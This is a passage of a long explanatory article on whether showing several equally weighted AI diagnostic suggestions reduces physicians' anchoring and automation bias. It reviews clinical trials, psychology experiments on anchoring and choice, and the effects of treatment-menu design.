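# Does presenting several equally weighted options reduce anchoring in AI-assisted clinical decisions?

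## What anchoring is and what an equal-weight display changes

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to an early value or suggestion when making a later judgment. In medicine, the early suggestion may come from a triage note, a first test result or a colleague's impression. Another source is clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or suggestions while they decide. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can supply a whole diagnosis in fluent, confident prose, and some clinicians follow it when it is wrong. One proposed remedy is to change the display, not the AI model, by showing several candidate diagnoses or treatments with no ranking or visual emphasis, so that no option stands out from the start.

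### One patient, three displays

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) retells a fictional case from a trial in Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman has trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that gets worse as the day goes on. A blood test has found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disorder in which the immune system disrupts the signal from nerve to muscle. The researchers planted an error in the AI output that physicians could consult. The output named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and cited as support an electromyogram (a recording of electrical activity in muscle) that the physicians had never received.

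Suppose the same model had also produced two diagnoses it rated as less likely, myasthenia gravis and Lambert–Eaton syndrome (a rarer disorder of the junction between nerve and muscle). A designer could display that output in three ways.

- A single-answer display names one diagnosis, ALS.
- A ranked list names all three in order of likelihood, with ALS at the top and myasthenia gravis under it.
- An equal-weight display names all three in the same size, wording and prominence, and in no meaningful order.

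The model's calculation is the same with either display. When the display shows a single answer, the physician has to think of myasthenia gravis herself, from memory or from the antibody result. The equal-weight display includes it in a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. It also hides the fact that the model ranked ALS first. That helps this patient, but it would deprive the physician of useful information when the diagnosis the model ranked first was correct.

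### Anchoring and its neighbours

In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1974 account of anchoring, people start from an initial value and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. The value can be irrelevant to the question; Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, count random numbers and meaningless reference points among the anchors that shift people's estimates. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes anchoring in medicine as a probability estimate that stays too close to its starting point after new data come in. Its example is an emergency physician who sends a patient home from the low-acuity area but would have admitted the same patient from the high-acuity area.

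Unlike a random number, an AI diagnosis is evidence, though of uncertain quality, so a physician who moves some way towards it may be acting sensibly. The shift is a bias only if it is larger than the quality of the advice justifies. An anchor can even help. Martínez and Martínez point out that clinicians who start from a true base rate, the frequency of a disease among similar patients, make better-calibrated estimates than clinicians who ignore it.

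Three other biases can lead to the same wrong entry in the woman's chart. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. A physician with this bias would read that an electromyogram supports ALS and never notice that the file contains no electromyogram. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), and later found it in clinics. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of automated electrocardiogram readings in which clinicians failed to correct a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, they gave unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

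Confirmation bias begins once a hypothesis is in mind. The physician looks for findings that support ALS, orders the tests that might show it, and explains away the antibodies. In premature closure, she stops looking as soon as ALS seems to fit. Clinicians treat this as a separate failing from anchoring. In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan*, a survey that gave physicians a list of ten biases, both ranked in the top three.

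In a vignette experiment, clinicians decide about written cases with one feature varied at random. Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues used one to show that a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced the physician's own. Martínez and Martínez accept the effect but dispute calling it anchoring, because the experimenters had not recorded what the physicians suspected beforehand, and the final diagnosis alone does not show how the suggestion influenced them. It might have shifted an existing impression, which would be anchoring, or it might have introduced a hypothesis that the physicians then set out to confirm.

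They propose an experiment that would separate the two. Half the physicians would get a neutral cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and the other half would get a suggested diagnosis. Within each half, some would write down their hypotheses before the cue and others after it. Researchers would also track which tests the physicians ordered, because a run of tests that could only support the suggested disease would point to confirmation bias.

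The distinction between anchoring and confirmation bias matters for screen design because their remedies differ. Martínez and Martínez list alternative reference points and several initial hypotheses among the remedies for anchoring. They say confirmation bias usually takes more effort to counter, such as a deliberate search for evidence against the favoured hypothesis. An equal-weight display is a lower-effort remedy, like those they list for anchoring.

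### Measuring the pull

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice on a numerical judgment by the weight of advice, which is the distance the judgment moves towards the advice divided by the initial gap between the two.

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a physician puts the chance of a disease at 40%, the AI estimates 70%, and she settles on 55%. Her weight of advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A physician who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

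The figure does not show whether she was right to move. She moved too little if the true chance was 70%, because she was anchored to her own first estimate, but she should not have moved at all if it was 40%. Using the formula also requires a first estimate made before the advice appeared, and recording one may change how she uses the advice.

A diagnosis can't fall halfway between ALS and myasthenia gravis, so anchoring in diagnosis needs a different measure. That measure is the rate of a given wrong answer with the advice minus its rate without. For example, if 6 of 100 unaided physicians wrongly answer ALS, and 30 of another 100 do so after an AI output has named it (both numbers are invented), the anchoring effect is 24 percentage points. The subtraction removes the six who would have made the mistake anyway. Adherence, the share of cases in which the clinician's final answer matches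 the AI's, counts them and so overstates the influence of the advice.

Anchoring is harder to measure with an equal-weight display, because researchers have to do the subtraction for every diagnosis on the list. If the display moves ten physicians from ALS to Lambert–Eaton syndrome and both diagnoses are wrong, fewer physicians choose ALS but the patient is no better off.

### How strong the pull is

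The largest body of evidence does not involve AI. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) covers 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Breathlessness in such a patient may well be caused by worsening heart failure, but it may also be caused by a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that needs urgent treatment. Before the physician saw the patient, a triage nurse typed in a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

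Physicians tested for embolism in 8.8% of visits where the visit line mentioned heart failure and in 13.4% where it did not, after adjustment for patients' recorded characteristics and for differences between physicians. When they did test, they did so 15.5 minutes later if the line mentioned heart failure. In the unadjusted counts, physicians found an embolism within 30 days in 43 patients whose line mentioned heart failure, but had caught only 2 of these (roughly 5%) in the emergency department. Among patients without the mention, they caught 231 of 1,081 there (roughly 21%). The 5% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 2 patients.

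Nurses do not assign such labels at random. The labelled patients had more severe heart failure and fewer signs of embolism, which would justify some of the difference in testing. Ly and colleagues argue that the label did not predict embolism, since the adjusted 30-day rates were 1.2% with it and 1.1% without. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a missed clot keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it, and the confidence interval on the difference (−0.23 to 0.36 percentage points) is wide relative to a rate of about 1%. They also concede that patients may have discussed their heart failure with both the nurse and the physician, in which case the physician was anchored by that conversation rather than by the nurse's typed record of it.

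Aberegg and Graham objected to the study. Replying in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, Ly and Song (2023) agreed that earlier anchoring research had used numerical anchors and that controlled experiments would be useful. The original paper suggests giving physicians the patient's signs and symptoms without naming any diagnosis, which goes further than listing several candidates.

Experiments with AI advice avoid the problem of non-random labels because the researchers decide which advice each clinician sees. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 US hospital clinicians read written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Predictions from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage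 points, while predictions from a deliberately and systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5), about four times the size of the gain.

Regulators had hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch such errors. When Jabbour and colleagues added image-based explanations to the biased predictions, the loss was still 9.1 points, and the difference from the loss without explanations could easily be chance. The fieldwork ended in January 2023, before chatbots became common in diagnosis. The study is still valuable because it includes a baseline without AI, which many later experiments lack.

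A reader study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* rates as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, produced far larger numbers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because this comparison includes no unaided readings, the difference combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones.

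The trial behind the myasthenia case has the same feature. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran it in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3% in the group given errors and 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Scores for the leading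 diagnosis alone were 76.1% in the group given errors and 90.5% in the other.

Those averages probably understate the gap on the flawed cases. Both groups had sound advice on three of the six cases, and if they did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points overall implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. Also, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The course did not make physicians immune to flawed advice, and Bihorac notes that we can't tell whether it made them less susceptible, because everyone took it.

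*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians notice and drop a bad AI recommendation when they can see how their patients fare. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, who had an invented disease. A worthless AI label marked each patient as highly or poorly sensitive to a drug, and after every decision the screen showed whether the patient had recovered.

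In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. Physicians treated 89.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 55.7% of the others. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78.3% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 36.8% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they later rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. In the first experiment, which allowed this comparison, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was predicted how much the labels affected their treatment decisions.

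Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the labels may have been reasonable, because no physician had prior knowledge of the disease to weigh against them and doctors learn to respect established classifications. These reasons justify deference for the early patients better than for the final ratings, when each physician had 60 outcomes to draw on. The experiments show that the labels influenced treatment, but with no group that worked without AI labels, they don't show how physicians would have treated the same patients on their own.

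One trial in real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports that an attempt to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot called PreA had assisted the consultation did hardly better than chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They considered this compelling evidence that physicians were not copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about anchoring, because the notes would look alike whenever the chatbot and physician would have agreed anyway, and comparing whole sets of notes could easily miss a few wrong suggestions that physicians accepted.

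### Five features that a display can vary

Choice architecture is the way a designer presents options. For an AI output, it consists of five features, described here for the woman with the drooping eyelids.

| Feature | Single-answer display | Ranked list | Equal-weight display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | One diagnosis | Three | Three |
| Order | None | By likelihood, ALS on top | None that carries meaning |
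| Visual weight | ALS has the screen to itself | May favour the top entry | Same size and prominence for all |
| Wording | "Most likely diagnosis" | "Most likely", then "also consider" | Same phrase for all |
| Timing | Before or after the physician's own view | Before or after | Before or after |

Giving options equal weight is harder than the last column makes it look. One option has to come first in a vertical list, and alphabetical order would put amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) back at the top. If the screen showed the invented electromyogram beside ALS and nothing beside the other two, the wording would favour ALS even if all three names were in the same type.

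A hospital that replaced a single-answer display with an equal-weight one would change the number of options, their order, their visual weight and their wording all at once. If its physicians then made fewer mistakes, nobody could tell which change was responsible. Researchers face the same problem. In a radiology experiment described in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, one group saw a single diagnosis with a brief rationale or none, while another saw five in descending order of likelihood, each with a short justification, so the displays differed in number, order and wording together.

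Timing is independent of the other four. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, the label always came before the physician's decision, which they describe as the most common arrangement in practice. The same three names could instead appear after the physician has written down her own diagnosis. She would then already have an anchor, and the list would have to move her away from it.

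## What theory predicts when one suggestion becomes several

An AI output that names only ALS gives the physician one hypothesis to test, which makes confirmation bias more likely. If the output also names myasthenia gravis, she can ask which diagnosis fits the evidence better. This is the main argument for showing several options. Psychologists have tested parts of it since about 1980, mostly outside medicine, and some of their experiments suggest that people can anchor on a list too.

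### Why a single suggestion sticks

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, attribute anchoring to the facts that an anchor brings to mind. If a researcher asks people whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks, they consider whether the price might be 40,000 and recall facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts are still fresh when they make their estimate, which is therefore too close to 40,000. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, give a similar account, in which people think more about features that fit the anchor and less about those that don't.

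A physician who reads "ALS" may do the same with her patient's symptoms. Trouble swallowing and weakness fit both ALS and myasthenia gravis, so they do little to distinguish the two diseases. The antibodies help much more. She is more likely to see this if she compares the diseases than if she checks ALS alone. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) describe the same idea in Platt's "strong inference", a scientific method in which researchers list plausible hypotheses and then gather data that distinguish them.

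On this account, trying harder should not help much, because effort doesn't change which facts come to mind. Mussweiler and colleagues cite experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explicit warning about the anchor reduced its effect. A remedy has to make people think of evidence for a different answer.

### Considering the opposite, or just an alternative

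Mussweiler and colleagues tested such a remedy on 60 car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter posing as a customer brought a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to their workplaces. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, then asked what it was worth. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy the car for 3,300 marks and sell it for 4,500. Half the participants also had to give arguments against the customer's figure before giving their own.

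When people were not asked for objections, their estimates averaged 3,563 marks after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043. When they were asked, the averages were 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. Listing objections reduced the anchoring effect by about two-thirds, although the size of the reduction is uncertain because each of the four groups had 15 people.

A follow-up with 31 students complicates this result. The students estimated the chances of two political events, including Chancellor Kohl's re-election, after seeing a figure of 20% or 80% that had supposedly come from a random draw. Some then listed three arguments for the event and others listed three against it. The arguments moved estimates in the direction they favored, whichever figure the students had seen, and the gap between estimates made after the two figures did not shrink significantly. Counterarguments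 therefore seem to shift a judgment whether or not it needs correcting. If alternatives on a screen work the same way, they will also draw some physicians away from a correct AI diagnosis.

Chapman and Johnson asked people to compare the probability of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, and then to estimate that probability. The digits affected the estimates of people who listed a reason that fitted the anchor and people who listed none, but not those of people who listed a reason against it. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked participants to write reasons for and against both possible answers to general-knowledge questions. Listing reasons against the chosen answer reduced overconfidence.

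In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) came closer to testing the effect of display. They told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both worked better than asking people to be fair and unbiased.

The diagnoses in a differential are rarely opposites. Myasthenia gravis, for example, is just a different disease from ALS. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether considering any plausible alternative, even one that isn't the opposite, would reduce bias. The 307 students left after exclusions read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, whose answers to a test of risk-taking showed no relationship between taking risks and success. Some then explained why risk-taking might go with success, why it might go with failure, or why it might not matter. Others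 explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group explained none. Everyone then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

| What students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Negative relationship only | 5.87 |
| No relationship only | 8.10 |
| Positive relationship only | 10.12 |
| Any two, in either order | 8.24 to 8.93 |

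Explaining one possibility moved students' ratings towards it, but explaining a second, whether or not it was the opposite of the first, brought the ratings back to about the control group's level. Students who had explained two possibilities were as confident as the others and, when justifying their ratings, were as likely to mention the possibility they had not explained as the two they had. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining one alternative prompts people to think of more. In a later experiment, the benefit depended on how plausible people found the alternative, so adding far-fetched diagnoses to an AI output is unlikely to help.

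The control group's average was above 7, so those students saw a positive relationship that the files did not contain, and so did the students who explained two possibilities. Considering an alternative removed the effect of the suggestion but did not change the students' existing beliefs. For a physician, the equivalent would be returning to her unaided accuracy, without the benefit of good advice.

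Most of these experiments also differ from an equal-weight display because they required people to produce reasons, whereas a display only supplies names, which a physician can read without thinking about any of them. Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023), in *If I Had All the Time in the World*, built a "consider the opposite" step into a prototype AI tool for diabetic eye disease and showed it to six ophthalmologists in Denmark. The doctors recognised the danger of anchoring but worried about the extra time and disagreed about whether the prototype would improve accuracy. The researchers asked for their opinions and did not measure their diagnoses.

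Physicians may also need less help considering alternatives than the argument implies. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports one experiment with medical professionals and two with undergraduates. Participants overlooked alternative causes when they reasoned from a cause to its effect, but not when they reasoned from an effect to its cause, as diagnosis normally requires. But an AI output that names ALS may reverse the direction of reasoning by prompting the physician to ask whether ALS would produce these symptoms. If so, showing a single diagnosis would cause the neglect of alternatives that a list is meant to prevent.

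### When the list becomes the anchor

The best-known evidence against lists comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a study of how people use a fault tree, which is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree, for a car that won't start, had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Some saw the full tree, and others saw a version missing three of the six named branches.

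Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the numbers for the version of the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. With the full tree, students assigned 7.8 failures in 100 to "all other problems" and 39 to those three branches. Students who saw the shorter tree should therefore have assigned 46.8 to "all other problems", but they assigned only about twice 7.8. They attributed most of the difference, roughly 30 failures in 100, to the three causes still listed. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches.

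The same could happen with an equal-weight display that names three wrong diagnoses. The physician would compare them carefully and pick the best of the three. Adding "or another condition" might not protect her, since the fault tree had such a category and people still underused it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the radiology experiment that compared one diagnosis with a list of five. They cite fault trees to explain why radiologists followed the list even when it was wrong, but they did not test that explanation.

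Some of this neglect may be sensible. A person who receives a diagram from an expert can reasonably assume that it includes the important causes, and a diagnosis missing from a good model's list is probably less likely. But the physician doesn't know how much less likely. A prediction set at least comes with a figure for how often it will omit the right label, because the statistical rule that builds it is designed to include that label at a stated rate.

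The fault-tree results seem to contradict those of Hirt and Markman, whose students went on to consider a possibility they had not explained. Two differences between the tasks could account for this. The firefighter problem had only three possible answers (positive, negative or no relationship), so anyone who had explained two of them could easily think of the third. The reasons a car might not start are open-ended, as most differential diagnoses are. Hirt and Markman's students also had to write explanations, while the students with fault trees only had to divide up 100 failures. A physician reading a list of diagnosis names is more like the students with fault trees.

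### Order, grouping and the option to wait

People read three names one at a time, even when the type size is equal. If the physician reads ALS first, she may begin testing that diagnosis before she reaches the others, so the process that Mussweiler and colleagues describe could start with the top entry. She may also stop at the first diagnosis that seems good enough. Shuffling the list for each patient would stop this effect from always favouring the same option, but would not remove it. A given wrong diagnosis in a list of three would still come first a third of the time.

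To tell whether a longer list has distorted a choice, researchers need to know what an undistorted one would look like. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule in 1959, now known as Luce's choice axiom. In its usual form, each option has a fixed strength *v*, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength of the options on offer:

P(A) = v(A) / (sum of v over all options)

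The axiom therefore implies that adding an option doesn't change the ratio between the shares of physicians who choose any two existing options. Suppose that 60 of 100 physicians would prescribe drug A and 40 would wait (these numbers are invented). If a designer adds drug B, with the same strength as A, the strengths become 60, 60 and 40. The axiom then predicts that 37.5% of physicians will choose each drug and 25% will wait. Under the axiom, adding a drug can't make more physicians wait, because it raises the total strength and so reduces the share of every existing option.

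People break Luce's rule, sometimes for good reasons. If B is nearly identical to A, the 60 physicians who want that kind of drug may divide evenly between the two while the other 40 still wait. This changes the ratio of A to waiting without anyone making a mistake. A rise in waiting from 40% to 50% would be harder to justify. It could happen because two similar drugs are hard to choose between and waiting avoids the choice. Status-quo bias, the tendency to keep the current plan because it is the current plan, would also increase waiting. Still, a physician who can't decide between two diagnoses may be right to wait and order another test.

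Luce's rule can also help separate the effects of the number of options from those of their visual weight. If adding Lambert–Eaton syndrome to a list only gives physicians another disease to consider, they should choose ALS and myasthenia gravis less often but in the same ratio as before. Removing the visual emphasis on ALS should change that ratio.

People's probabilities and choices also tend to depend on how the possibilities are grouped, which is called partition dependence. They anchor on an even split across the groups they see. Fischhoff and colleagues found a version of this with fault trees when people judged a branch more important after it was presented as two separate branches.

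For the woman with the drooping eyelids, an even split across a list of three diseases would give ALS a third of the weight. A designer could instead show two groups, with ALS under motor neuron disease and the other two under disorders of the neuromuscular junction. An even split between the groups would give ALS half, because it is the only disease in its group. Both displays weight their options equally, and neither grouping is obviously neutral. Researchers have tested the same idea with treatments by regrouping the drugs on an order menu.

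### What hiding the probabilities costs

An equal-weight display also omits the model's estimate of how likely each diagnosis is. Suppose a calibrated model, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, gives diagnosis A a probability of 0.70, B 0.20 and C 0.10. The clinician has findings that the model did not use, and they are twice as likely under B as under A or C. To combine the two sources, she multiplies each probability by the relative likelihood of her findings under that diagnosis (2 for B, 1 for A and C), then divides each result by the total, 1.20.

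| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weight of the clinician's findings | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Product | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance after combining both | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Chance if she reads the options as equally likely | 25% | 50% | 25% |

If she sees the probabilities, she should choose A, and she will be right 58% of the time. If she instead assumes that options displayed equally are equally likely, she will choose B and believe she has a 50% chance of being right, when the true chance is 33%. Hiding the probabilities therefore lowers her accuracy by 25 percentage points in cases like this one.

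Now suppose the model's ranking is worthless and the three diagnoses are equally likely, so the bottom row of the table is correct. A clinician who trusted the model's probabilities would choose A and be right 25% of the time, while one who saw the equal-weight display would choose B and be right 50% of the time. This gain of 25 percentage points is the same size as the earlier loss, so the equal-weight display improves accuracy overall only if the ranking is worthless in more than half of such cases.

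The model gives A 3.5 times the probability of B, so a clinician who uses its probabilities should switch to B only if her own findings favour B by more than 3.5 to 1. With an equal-weight display, she should choose B if her findings favour it at all. The two displays therefore lead a careful clinician to different answers only when her findings favour B by less than 3.5 to 1.

Anchoring changes this calculation because an anchored clinician gives her own findings too little weight. Suppose her findings favour B by 5 to 1 over each of the others, which makes B the best choice, at 56% against 39% for A. If seeing A at 70% makes her treat those findings as though they favoured B by only 2 to 1, she will choose A. The equal-weight display would lead her to choose B, raising her chance of being right by 17 percentage points, even though the model's probabilities were accurate. This is the strongest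 case for hiding the probabilities, and it depends on clinicians having good evidence of their own that they would otherwise discount.

This reasoning assumes that the model has not already used the clinician's findings. If it has, multiplying by them again counts them twice, and A should stay at 70%. The example also considers only which diagnosis is most likely. If B is dangerous and treatable, a 33% chance may be ample reason to test for it, and an equal-weight display could help by reminding the clinician to do so.

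### Predictions for the experiments

Each of these arguments implies a result that researchers could look for by changing one feature of a display and holding the rest constant.

| Comparison | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| One wrong diagnosis, or the same one plus the right answer | Fewer clinicians choose the wrong diagnosis when the right one is beside it |
| Names alone, or names for which clinicians must write reasons | If explaining does the work, names alone have little effect |
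| A list without the right answer, or no AI | Fewer clinicians with the list find the right answer |
| The same list in a different order | If position matters, whichever option comes first gains choices |
| The same options in different groups | An option gains choices when it has a group to itself |
| One treatment, or two similar ones | Under Luce's axiom, fewer clinicians wait; if choosing is hard, more do |
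| The same options with or without probabilities | Hiding them hurts when the model is accurate and the clinician's own evidence is weak, and helps when the ranking is poor |

Some of these effects could cancel out in an average. If a list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases and improved accuracy by 5 points in those, but lowered it by 20 points in the other 20%, overall accuracy would not change. An experiment that reported only the average would miss both effects.

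## Treatment menus without AI, in vignettes and in clinics

Since the 1990s, researchers have tested how the length and layout of a treatment menu affect what physicians prescribe. No AI model produced the options in these studies. In many of the studies, the physician already has a plan, such as a referral or a repeat prescription, and the menu includes something else she could do.

### One drug or two

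Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, mailed physicians written cases in two versions that differed only in whether they included an extra option. One case, which 287 Ontario family physicians answered, described a patient with a painful, arthritic hip whom anti-inflammatory drugs had not helped. The plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon, and the physicians could also start a new drug. Half could choose one drug or none, while the other half could choose either of two similar drugs or none.

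The share of physicians who prescribed a drug fell from 72% when one was on offer to 53% when two were. Under Luce's axiom, it should have risen to about 84% if the two drugs were equally attractive. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some physicians found it hard to choose between two similar drugs and avoided the choice by starting neither.

Similar shifts occurred when neurologists and neurosurgeons decided which patients should have carotid artery surgery first, and when 41 members of Ontario's parliament decided whether to close a hospital. An extra option could push people towards the status quo, or towards whichever option was least like the others. If the second effect carries over to diagnosis, it could harm the woman with the drooping eyelids. A physician who couldn't decide between myasthenia gravis and Lambert–Eaton syndrome, the two similar diagnoses, might settle on ALS, even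 if the display gave it no emphasis. That is a guess, since nobody in these experiments was making a diagnosis.

Redelmeier and Shafir called such effects "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions", according to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* (1995). As a simple check, Redelmeier suggested naming the second-best option after choosing and confirming that the first is better.

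Roswarski and Murray (2006), in *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, repeated the hip case with primary and emergency care physicians affiliated with Indiana University Medical Center, and 192 replied. When they had one drug to consider, 54.5% prescribed, compared with 56.0% when they had two. If half the physicians read each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 13 points to a rise of about 16. That rules out a fall as large as the original 19 points, but not a smaller one.

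Roswarski and Murray did find the old pattern in one subgroup. Among physicians who did not supervise medical students, 33.3% put off prescribing when there was one drug and 63% when there were two. Among supervisors, the share fell from 49.3% to 37%, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The proposed explanation is that supervising students teaches physicians to reason through a choice. But the overall percentages imply that only about a quarter of the respondents, some 50 people, did not supervise students. The researchers also looked at experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and with that many characteristics tested, a result in one subgroup of 50 is weak evidence.

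*The Context of Available Options Affects Health Care Decisions* (Dumas, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2012) supports the 1995 result with new cases, written for 155 psychiatrists, 149 gynaecologists and 89 nurse managers. Each case set one option against either one or two alternatives. In all three professions, people chose that option more often when there were two alternatives. In the psychiatric case the two alternatives were variants of a medication, but in the gynaecological case they were much less alike and some of their consequences differed. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require near-identical drugs.

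Dumas and colleagues advise professionals to judge each option by itself before comparing it with the others. This advice is in tension with the main argument for listing several diagnoses, which is that physicians can compare them. Physicians could do both, in that order, but it would take longer than reading a list.

### A larger trial with the opposite result

Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, studied the question again with US primary care physicians. They recruited the physicians through an online survey panel in May 2024 and paid them about $22 each. Of the 451 who took part, an independent data manager removed 49 for answering too fast or failing attention checks. The remaining 402 each read two cases. The 200 in the control group saw one alternative to the current plan in each case. The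 other 202 saw two alternatives in the first case and two, three or four in the second.

The first case updated the earlier one about the hip patient. The current plan was to refer the patient to an orthopaedic surgeon without trying another drug. Each alternative kept the referral and added a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), the class that includes ibuprofen. In the second case, a patient with chronic back pain had taken a three-day supply of oxycodone, an opioid, about two weeks earlier and was asking for another. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested an NSAID instead.

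Altinger and colleagues tried to make the number of alternatives the only thing that varied. All the drugs they offered were NSAIDs with similar benefits, risks and dosing schedules. For each physician, the software drew the NSAIDs at random from a longer list, so that one drug's popularity could not explain the result. The researchers told physicians to assume that costs were equal and that there was no single right answer.

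Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when they saw one alternative and 62.1% when they saw two or more. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 3.30. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.) If the control group's rate is 44.0%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 46% to 72% among physicians who saw two or more alternatives, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large.

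The share choosing an alternative rose from 30.5% to 56.4% in the opioid case and from 57.5% to 67.8% in the hip case. Researchers have tested versions of the hip case three times and got a different result each time.

| Hip case | Started a drug when offered one | Started a drug when offered two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% | −19 points |
| Roswarski and Murray | 54.5% | 56.0% | +1.5 points |
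| Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.8% | +10.3 points |

The 2025 paper's discussion section gives different figures for the first row. It states that 47% of physicians chose an alternative when offered one and 28% when offered two, but those are the shares that started no drug, in reverse order. Collins (2025), *More options, more action*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the correct 72% and 53%.

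The 29-point gap between the first row and the last is unlikely to be due to chance. Altinger and colleagues suggest that their design was more rigorous, or that physicians now know more about treating hip osteoarthritis. They also specified the dose, frequency and route of every drug, which may have made the choice easier. Any of these explanations could be right. But they criticise the original hip case because every option included the surgical referral, and their own version has the same feature. A physician who "chose an alternative" in the hip case had only added a drug to the plan. Choosing an alternative meant replacing the current treatment only in the opioid case.

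Women also made up 58.0% of the trial's control group but 41.1% of the other group, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. The adjusted odds ratio accounts for each physician deciding two cases, but not for this imbalance. The imbalance would matter if, for example, men were more willing than women to drop the opioid regardless of how many NSAIDs they saw.

### How the results compare with random picking

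A physician who picks at random is more likely to choose an NSAID when the menu lists more of them. She would choose an NSAID half the time from a menu of one NSAID and one opioid, and 80% of the time from a menu of four NSAIDs and one opioid. A longer menu could therefore move choices away from the current plan without changing anyone's mind. The table compares random picking with what physicians chose in the opioid case. The last column applies Luce's axiom and takes the strength of each NSAID from the first row.

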